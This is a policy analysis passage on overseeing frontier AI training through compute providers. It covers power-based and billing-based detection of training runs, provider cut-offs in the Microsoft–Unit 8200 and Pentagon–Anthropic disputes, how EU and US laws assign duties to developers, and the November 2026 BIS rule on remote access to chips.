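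Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detected training from power measured at the edge of the site. In a large run, the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms for 1% of inference loads. Two readings a second were enough, so a landlord could in principle detect training without access to the servers.

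The data all came from a simulation in which one job accounted for 90% of the computing load. A single meter at Colossus II would measure the combined work of SpaceX and Anthropic. Other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

When few jobs are training, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. If a provider checked 10,000 jobs and 100 of them were training, Rahman and Tajdari's error rates would give about 99 correct flags and about 300 mistaken ones. Each provider has few customers with enough chips for a frontier run, so it could avoid most of these mistakes by checking only those customers.

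Classifiers can also fail on ordinary work that is missing from their examples. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tried two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on recordings of a chip processing users' prompts, which is part of inference. One version mistook 2.4% of the recordings for training, and the stricter version mistook all of them. The paper proposes recording a customer's declared work and checking whether later power readings match it, which requires no examples of training.

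*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may weaken as the two become more alike. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding its better answers, and the chips run inference while the model writes those attempts.

### Counting operations from a bill

A provider can estimate the size of a job, even without knowing its type, by putting the chip-hours from its own bills into the formula given earlier for the size of a training run. If it can't measure utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach, it can assume a default figure, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests.

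An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If a training run reaches 35% of that, each chip performs about 1.26 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 80 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips for about 110 days. At the reserved price of $2.50 per chip-hour used earlier, the run would cost about $200 million.

A chip can be busy nearly all the time and still reach only 35% of its peak speed. Heim and colleagues illustrate the threshold of 10^26 operations with 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of peak speed, but that works out to about 1.6 × 10^26. About 38,000 chips would reach the threshold in the same time.

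The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. A bill for 80 million H100-hours means about 5.8 × 10^25 operations at 20% utilisation, well under the threshold, and 1.4 × 10^26 at 50%, well over it. Server readings would narrow the range, but a provider of bare metal may not have them.

A bill also covers everything the customer did, so it sets only an upper limit on the size of any one run. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At $2.50 per H100-hour, that would buy about 3.6 billion H100-hours, enough for 45 runs of 10^26 operations. Downing reported that most of the money went on research and development, but that may have meant many small experiments, so nobody could tell from the total whether Anthropic had carried out thirty runs of that size or none.

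Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers calculate each large customer's total compute use and report it twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an approved auditor. They rate these audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive.

### Several clouds, several partial counts

Ordinary use of several providers splits the count, as the foreclosure did in the earlier example. Suppose a lab trains a model on one cloud with 8 × 10^25 operations, refines it with another 4 × 10^25 on a second cloud where chips are available, and serves users from a third. Training takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total. At 35% utilisation, the first provider bills about 63 million H100-hours and the second about 32 million, both below the 80 million needed for a run of 10^26 operations.

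Anthropic's work is spread more widely than this. By November 2026 it had committed at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). With up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX and the $125.2 billion equipment lease, the total is about $522 billion, and no supplier accounts for as much as a quarter of it. The contracts run for different periods, so the shares in any month could be quite different.

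Anthropic's prospectus contains evidence both for and against relying on cloud companies to monitor it. According to Forlini, the prospectus warns that cloud suppliers might learn about Anthropic's business, including its compute requirements. A cloud company that sees a customer suddenly order far more chips of one type can guess that a larger model is coming, and its staff know the industry well enough to guess accurately. But software spreads Anthropic's jobs across its suppliers, so each has only a partial view. The warning also concerns how Anthropic runs its business, and is not evidence that suppliers can read its code.

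Providers could combine their records. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a system like the one banks use to share signs of fraud. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with one another, and Egan and Heim recommend that the US government first explain what antitrust law allows them to share. Or a regulator could collect the counts itself, add them up and compare the result with the lab's own total. A large gap would justify an inquiry, though different assumptions about utilisation could explain a small one.

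### Confidentiality

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, for the view that customer checks by cloud companies are incompatible with privacy rules. Critics of an American proposal to verify every foreign cloud customer said it would harm privacy and make American providers less competitive.

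Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme covers only the few companies that use enough computing for a frontier model. European data protection law mainly protects individuals and puts fewer limits on information about companies. Egan and Heim add that providers already hold the usage data, so using it requires no new loss of privacy. These are good arguments for monitoring a lab that rents 30,000 chips, but they don't support a rule that covers every customer.

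Monitoring could also expose trade secrets, which matters because many providers compete with the labs they supply. The more closely Google or SpaceX measured Anthropic's jobs, the more it might learn about the models Anthropic was building. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers recovered a neural network's design from such physical measurements. Privacy law offers labs little protection because they are companies, not people.

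One solution is for an approved auditor to hold the detailed readings instead of the provider, or for the chips to report directly to a regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips with built-in meters that count operations, and methods for checking particular facts about a job without access to the customer's code or data. The lab would then have to trust the auditor or the chip's designer, and Google designs many of the chips that Anthropic uses.

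### Cutting a customer off

Cutting off a customer is technically simple for a provider. Heim and colleagues also describe milder measures, such as reducing a customer's capacity or holding back a large cluster until the customer shows that it has notified the government of a planned run. Contracts limit these measures, since a provider that cuts off a customer without legal grounds may owe damages. Providers also have a financial reason not to act, because a long reservation is worth a great deal of money to them. Some providers may have negotiated a special right to cut off a customer, as Musk claims SpaceX did with Anthropic.

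No compute provider has publicly reported stopping a frontier training run because of what the customer was training. Two recent disputes show how providers behave when a customer's conduct or a government gives them a reason to cut off the customer.

#### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had said in May that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. After the reports, Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate.

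On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The investigators used Microsoft's own business records and did not look at the customer's data. The records supported parts of the reporting, including that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so it had contractual grounds to act.

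Ordinary records were therefore enough to confirm a suspicion, but the suspicion came from journalists, even though Microsoft had the records all along. Microsoft disabled only some of the unit's services, seven weeks after the first report. By then, according to the *Guardian*, the unit had already moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli government.

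#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the second dispute, the US government put pressure on Anthropic's suppliers. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the US military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used mainly against foreign suppliers. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic."

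Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have military contracts. Taken literally, Hegseth's statement would have forced them to choose between those contracts and supplying Anthropic, which then got nearly all its computing from cloud companies. The formal designation in early March was narrower. Anthropic said it covered only the use of Claude in work under Pentagon contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep offering Claude to its other customers, and Amazon and Google also kept offering it outside defence work. None of the three stopped supplying Anthropic with computing.

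Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in late March. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Anthropic's prospectus still listed the Pentagon among its risk factors in October (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

The government had objected to the limits Anthropic placed on its customers, not to any training run. If the three cloud companies had obeyed the broad version, they would have stopped both Anthropic's training and its service to users, because they could close its accounts without working out which jobs were training. In May, Anthropic arranged additional computing from SpaceX, which is also a major military contractor.

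## Whom the laws on frontier training name

The European Union and three American states have laws on frontier AI, and all of them put the duties on the company that develops the model. Two earlier American measures also included duties for whoever held or ran the computing cluster, but a president revoked one and a governor vetoed the other. No law on frontier AI required Amazon, Google and Microsoft to find out what Anthropic was training when they kept supplying it during its dispute with the Pentagon.

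### The EU's "provider"

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. It makes the "provider" responsible, meaning the company that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The term does not refer to compute providers.

The definition does not mention who owns the machines, so Anthropic is the provider of Claude whether it trains Claude on Amazon's chips or SpaceX's. A bank that paid an outside firm to train a model and then sold the model under its own name would be the provider.

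The EU AI Act applies when a company puts a model on the EU market, wherever the model was trained. A company that trains a model in Texas or Abu Dhabi has to comply if it offers the model to European customers. A company that trains one in France but uses it only for minor internal work might have no obligations, because it would not have put the model on the market.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The model's provider must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The provider must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said it expects developers to estimate a large run's total operations before it begins,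 since they plan their clusters months ahead.

The provider of a model with systemic risk must secure both the model and its physical infrastructure, which is awkward for a lab that rents its compute. At Colossus 1, SpaceX controls the locks and the guards, so Anthropic could secure the infrastructure only through its contract. If the guards let a thief in, under these provisions the Commission could fine Anthropic but not SpaceX.

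#### Training for someone else, and modifying a model

Under the 2025 guidelines, if company A commissions a model from company B and puts it on the market, A is the provider. A is also the provider if it trains a model and uploads it to a website that B runs. When a consortium has a model built, the provider is usually its coordinator but sometimes the consortium itself, depending on the facts. SK Telecom, which leads the South Korean group described earlier, would therefore probably be the provider if the group offered its model in Europe. The group's training run used just under 10^25 operations, so the presumption of systemic risk wouldn't apply, but a provider's ordinary duties would.

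A company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, a company that used 3 × 10^25 to modify it would be the provider of the new version, while one that used 10^25 would not. Modifiers often can't find out how much computing the original took, so the guidelines then substitute a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

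#### Figures that the cloud company holds

Providers must keep technical documentation, including the amount of compute, time and energy used for training, and give it to regulators on request. A lab that rents its chips can work out some of these figures more easily than others.

Under the guidelines, a developer can estimate the operations either by applying the formula given earlier to its chips or by calculating the total from the model's design and the amount of training data. Either way, the estimate should be accurate to within 30%.

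A lab can usually do that because its contract lists the chips and its own software records how busy they were, but a cloud company working from bills might not be able to. In the earlier example of 80 million H100-hours, the true total could be about 43% below or above an estimate that assumed 35% utilisation.

The cloud company or the landlord has better information about energy use, because it reads the meter. The Act lets a provider that doesn't know its energy use estimate it from the computing used. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would use at most 56 gigawatt-hours over 80 million chip-hours. The rest of the servers, the network and the cooling could add nearly the same amount, though this differs from site to site.

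The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, a developer that can't estimate its energy use because a compute or hardware company hasn't provided essential information may say so, but must state what is missing. The Act's rules on general-purpose models don't oblige the supplier to provide that information.

### California, New York and Illinois

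California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun training one. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and later refinement. The developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing, so a company can come under SB 53 on the first day of a training run.

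Renting chips counts as using them, so the law covers OpenAI and Anthropic. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, but OpenAI is the frontier developer because it starts the training runs.

Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a parent with it. Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, which is presumably too little for control, so Google's revenue wouldn't count toward Anthropic's total.

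Revenue matters only for a company that has trained a frontier model. Oracle's revenue is far above $500 million, but leasing out chips doesn't make it a frontier developer. A start-up with a billion dollars from investors and no sales could spend about $200 million renting enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations, and it would owe only the lighter duties.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a different test. It covered companies that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. The bill valued that computing at average published cloud prices, so a company that trained on its own chips couldn't stay under the limit by reporting a low internal cost. If a developer sold a model and kept no rights in it, the buyer took over the developer's duties.

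Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, largely adopts California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue threshold. But New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadline depends on the incident's severity, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS also finds that both laws impose obligations only on developers.

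Illinois has enacted a third law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) classes all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt separately with the companies that trained models and the parties that held the machines. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful models. The reports had to describe the companies' training, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests.

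The order also covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, but it required them to report only the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

Until the department set its own definitions, the threshold for models was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had a fast network between them and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. That takes about 50,000 H100s counting 8-bit operations, or about 100,000 counting 16-bit operations. At 35% of its theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 33 days.

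Colossus 1 would easily have qualified under the order. SpaceX would have reported the site, and Anthropic would have reported any frontier model it trained there. The two reports would have been independent, and officials could have checked whether Anthropic's was plausible for a site of that size.

The definition described a physical object, so investors couldn't have avoided it by dividing ownership of the chips among 16 vehicles. But the order was somewhat unclear about who should report. In Anthropic's first chip deal, the vehicle acquires the racks and Fluidstack possesses them, so both might have had to report the same cluster.

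In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but never finalised it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Some senators also wanted to regulate the hardware. A Senate bill from the 2023–2024 Congress, available on GovInfo, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. One section covered oversight of frontier models, advanced chips and "infrastructure-as-a-service", or computing rented over a network. The bill didn't become law.

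### SB 1047 and the cluster operator

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have put most of its duties on developers. The bill defined a developer as anyone who carried out the initial training of a model that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The definition also covered anyone who refined such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

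The bill also covered anyone who operated a cluster of roughly the size in the executive order. The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. The operator would have had to

- establish who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- keep records of the customer's access and give them to the state's attorney general on request
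- be able to shut down promptly all the machines that the customer was using to train or run its models.

These duties applied to the operator, regardless of who owned the chips. At the hypothetical site with 100,000 chips, they would have applied to the cloud company but not to the lender or the landlord. They would not have applied to Anthropic's chip vehicle either, because Fluidstack runs the racks.

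A lab could have unintentionally stayed below the threshold that triggered the operators' duties. In the earlier example, a lab trains with 8 × 10^25 operations on one cloud and 4 × 10^25 on another, so neither operator supplies enough for a covered model. Both operators could have complied with the bill without asking the lab anything, even though the lab would have been a developer once its total passed 10^26.

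Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous in some uses. The veto is therefore weak evidence of whether duties on cluster operators would work or be acceptable by themselves. SB 53 left out those duties and instead set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. If California builds it, the state will be a compute provider.

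### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made three proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

#### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House in July, defines a frontier developer as an entity that has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The wording is essentially California's, and the threshold is again 10^26 operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, describes duties for developers and for the independent organisations that would check them, but mentions none for compute providers or chip owners.

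The July bill has three tiers. Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents, as *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue over three years and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier.

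The spending test counts money "without regard to whether such amounts are expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized", so a lab's rent for chips counts the same whether its accountants call the contract a lease or a service. OpenAI's research and development used about $8 billion of computing in 2025 alone, so its spending over three years must be well above $10 billion.

The revenue test is less well designed because a company has to pass both tests to reach a higher tier. A company that had spent $12 billion on training but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier.

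The emergency powers also apply to the developer. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could order the developer to suspend work on it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with fines of up to $10 million a day for violations. The order would still apply if the developer moved to another cluster, whereas a cut-off by a single cloud company would not.

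A lab that ignored the order would be harder to deal with, because the summary from Trahan's office doesn't describe any power to make the cloud company switch off the machines. The summary also calls the section the exclusive means by which federal officials may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so a court might doubt whether officials could use another law to order the cloud company to do so on those grounds.

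The incidents that a developer must report include unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. If staff at a Gulf data centre copied an American lab's weights from the chips' memory, the lab would have to report the theft, but the company with custody of the building might be the only one that knew about it.

The House referred the bill to committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan has since produced a revised version, but Hashim and colleagues report that Rep. Jay Obernolte, the lead sponsor in July, has not formally joined it.

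The revised bill also leaves stronger state laws alone. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could displace the three state laws on frontier developers. The July bill was narrower, but before the revision it still barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident reporting obligations on developers. Because the bar concerned developers, a state might still have been able to regulate cluster operators, as SB 1047 would have done.

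#### MONITOR and SAFE AI

Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues say it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. That approval wouldn't depend on where or on whose chips the developer trained the model.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, who published an outline in November. Jacobs's office said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency "from frontier labs". Hashim and colleagues add that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers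 would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

Placing evaluators with the developer makes sense in an industry where developers rent their chips. Inspectors at Colossus 1 could see the racks, but only Anthropic's staff could show them the code and the test results.

The draft also comes closer than the other two to regulating computing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could require companies to follow limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the input that outsiders can measure most easily. A limit on computing would bind the developer, but CAISI would need to know how much of the developer's computing went into training to check compliance.

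Suppose CAISI allowed a lab 10^27 operations of training a year, or about 800 million H100-hours at 35% utilisation. By the earlier estimate, Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 alone would have bought more than four times as much, so CAISI couldn't tell from its bills whether it had kept to the limit. CAISI would have to rely on the lab's records or find a way to check them against its suppliers' records.

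Neither Jacobs' office nor Hashim and colleagues mention a duty on those suppliers. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately.

### Four arrangements under the laws

A lab that trains on rented chips is the responsible party under all of these laws. An owner that only leases out its chips has no duty under any law now in force. Responsibility is less clear when a cloud company trains a model for a client or when two companies share a training run.

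Suppose a cloud company's engineers design and run the training of a model that a client has ordered and paid for. EU law names the client if the client sells the model under its own name. Under the American formula, the cloud company trained the model and the client initiated the training, so both are probably frontier developers. If the client had instead used a managed training service with its own code and data, the cloud company would have a good argument that it only supplied a tool and did not train the model.

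The cloud company might also have to report on the model when handing it over to the client. Under the FRONTIER bill, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the handover is "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model". The exception would cover a client that wanted to refine the model further, but probably not one that meant to put it straight into a product.

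Suppose that two companies train one model together, with one supplying 8 × 10^25 operations and the other 4 × 10^25. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model. But the FRONTIER bill applies to an entity that trained the model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and neither company used that much alone. Both are frontier developers if the phrase refers to the model's total, and neither is if it refers to each company's share. California's definition more strongly supports counting each share separately, because it refers to the computing power that the person has used or intends to use. A regulator would no doubt argue for the total, since companies could otherwise escape the law by splitting the work.

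The EU avoids this problem because it counts compute per model and then looks for whoever places the model on the market. It still has to choose between partners, so its guidelines point to the coordinator. SpaceX and Anthropic are a simpler case. They share the Colossus II site but train separate models, so each is responsible for its own.

The table leaves out MONITOR and SAFE AI. Both would probably cover a lab that trains on rented chips, but whether they cover the two harder cases depends on how their final texts define a developer.

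| Law | A lab trains on rented chips | A cloud company trains a model for a client | Two companies share one run | An owner only leases out chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lab | Client, if it sells the model under its own name | Usually the coordinator | No duty |
| SB 53, and RAISE as amended | Lab | Probably both | Both, or neither if the law counts each company's share separately | No duty |
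| 2023 executive order (revoked) | Lab reports the model; compute provider reports a large cluster | Cloud company reports the model and the cluster; client perhaps reports the model too | Both report the model; whoever holds a large cluster reports it | Owner probably reports a large cluster |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Lab; cluster operator checks the lab | Cloud company, as developer and as operator | Unclear which is the developer; each cluster operator checks its customers | No duty unless it also operates the cluster |
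| FRONTIER Act, July version (pending) | Lab | Probably both | Both, or neither if the law counts each company's share separately | No duty |

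## Export controls and the remote use of chips

An owner that only leases out its chips has no duties under the laws on frontier training, but it can have some under American export law, which regulates the chips themselves. Until November 2026, those duties mostly ended once the chips had a lawful owner abroad. A Malaysian company could buy thousands of H100s and rent them to a developer in Beijing, even though Nvidia needed a licence to sell that developer any.

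### Why the law followed the chip

The Export Administration Regulations apply when someone ships an item out of the United States, ships it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country to a new user or use. Whether a licence is needed depends on the item, destination, recipient and purpose. A customer who rents a chip over the internet sends in data and gets back a trained model, while the chip stays where it is.

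In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that letting people abroad run software on an American server was not an export, as long as they couldn't download it.

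The opinion mattered little for AI until October 2022, when BIS began restricting sales of accelerators to China. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company, wherever it is located, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, after its decision to drop a later rule had left companies unsure (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore couldn't buy the chips without a licence, but it could rent them from a Singaporean company.

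### Reports of training abroad

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran. Renting capacity this way did not in itself break American law. Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). Its chip deals with Nvidia reportedly total $12 billion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

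The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that China could have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and to 2.8 million a year later. Its range for 2026 is 680,000 to 1.46 million, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The central estimate for 2026 is a little less than the compute Anthropic alone used at the end of 2025, and many Chinese companies would share that capacity.

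Restricted chips also reach China itself. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips have done so, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is not far below the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so a complete ban on remote access would still leave Chinese developers with a lot of American computing power.

### Earlier attempts to cover use

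In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud companies. It would have required them to verify the identity of every foreign customer, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer's training of a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Because the rule applied according to the provider's nationality, it would have covered an American cloud company's customers wherever the chips were, but not the customers of a Malaysian company that bought Nvidia chips and rented them out under its own name. The Biden administration left office without finalising the rule.

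The AI diffusion rule, which BIS published in January 2025, returned to controlling the chips themselves and would have required a licence to send advanced accelerators almost anywhere in the world. It also created exceptions and a general authorisation for trusted companies. According to the BIS notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES*, this authorisation was for data centres that owned their computing capacity. Microsoft could have applied for it, but OpenAI and Anthropic could not have done so for the capacity they rented. A site where one company owned the chips and another ran them would not have fitted the category well.

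The diffusion rule would have controlled the unpublished weights of some advanced models as well as chips, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and BIS never enforced it. At the same time, BIS warned of a narrow control on use. Supplying chips to a foreign cloud company could need a licence if the supplier knew that a customer from an embargoed country would use them to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

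The rules for selling chips to China itself also cover remote use. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires, as a condition of approval, that the Chinese buyer have rigorous customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the regulations, to give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access. The House passed it in January 2026. Another bill from this year, the Cloud Security Act, also deals with remote access. The Commerce Department acted under its existing powers while both bills were in Congress.

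### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) came out on 16 November and took effect three days later, before the public could comment, because it is an interim final rule. In its press release, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and said the aim was to bring protections on remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

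Under the rule, anyone who ships or transfers chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing to a covered company. Covered companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. The rule doesn't redefine renting as an export. Its text covers data centres anywhere abroad, which contradicts Johnson's description of the data centre as having to be in an embargoed country.

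#### How much computing counts

BIS measures capacity by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The threshold is 12 million TPP, so a data centre reaches it with about 760 H100s or about 300 of the newer Blackwell chips.

A cluster of 760 H100s is tiny next to a frontier cluster. At 35% of their 16-bit speed, the chips would take about 14 months to perform 10^25 operations and 12 years to perform 10^26. BIS says it wants to stop the training and running of advanced models, so it has set the threshold far below what a frontier training run needs. The low threshold can still catch a customer that divides its work, but it also catches companies that could never train a frontier model.

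The count covers one data centre or several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share work and data over a network as a single system. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry should comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity. The meaning of "aggregate" is open to dispute. If it refers to all covered customers at a site, two Chinese companies renting 400 H100s each would together exceed the limit, though neither would alone. Nobody has to add up what one customer rents from unconnected operators, but scattered small clusters are much less useful for training than one large cluster.

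#### Who needs the licence

| Situation | Who needs a licence | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| New chips for a data centre that will supply covered companies above the threshold | The exporter, or whoever ships the chips on | From 19 November 2026 |
| A data centre abroad starts supplying them after the chips arrive | The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer | From 19 November 2026 |
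| A data centre was already supplying them | The data centre | By 17 February 2027 |
| New chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | The exporter, or whoever transfers the chips, unless the buyer has an American parent or headquarters | From 19 November 2026 |

Shipments already on their way may qualify for an extra month, until 21 December. BIS will consider applications to supply covered companies case by case. The licence requirement for the five countries is a separate control on possession. BIS justified it by a higher risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere.

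Suppose an American company sells 5,000 H100s to an investment vehicle in Norway. A Norwegian company houses and runs them, and a reseller rents 1,000 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese developer. If the seller knew about this plan when it shipped the chips, it needed a licence. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge from evidence that a company avoided finding out.

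If the reseller found its Chinese customer a year after delivery, the seller might have had no reason to suspect anything. The duty would then fall on the Norwegian side, because the chips would have a new use. Morrison Foerster notes that this duty covers even a company that had no part in the original sale. The rule names the owner and the operator without saying which should apply for a licence. The vehicle has no staff to check customers, so the operator would probably have to check them. If a lender later seized the chips, it would become the owner and might need a licence for a customer it hadn't chosen.

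The reseller's position is less clear. It has neither title to the chips nor custody of them, and, as Wiley points out, the rule doesn't fully overturn the old view that selling computing time is not an export. But the rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so the operator also has to know who the reseller's customers are, and it will need a contract that requires the reseller to disclose them.

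The required checks go further than the licence test. Exporters and data centres have to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the covered countries. A Singaporean developer with a Chinese minority investor may not be a covered company, but its supplier would still have to identify the investor.

#### The exception for recommender systems

Access used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and posts that people see, doesn't need a licence but has reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). BIS considers these systems a smaller threat to national security. The exception should help Chinese online retailers and social media companies, some of which also develop large language models.

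Only one part of the rule depends on what the customer computes. A supplier can get the customer's name and the number of chips from its contract, but it may need access to the job to tell a recommender from a language model. The power-reading methods that researchers tested this year mostly distinguish training from inference, and companies train both kinds of model. Operators will probably have to rely on customers' declarations, backed by whatever monitoring the contract allows.

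### Reactions and legal doubts

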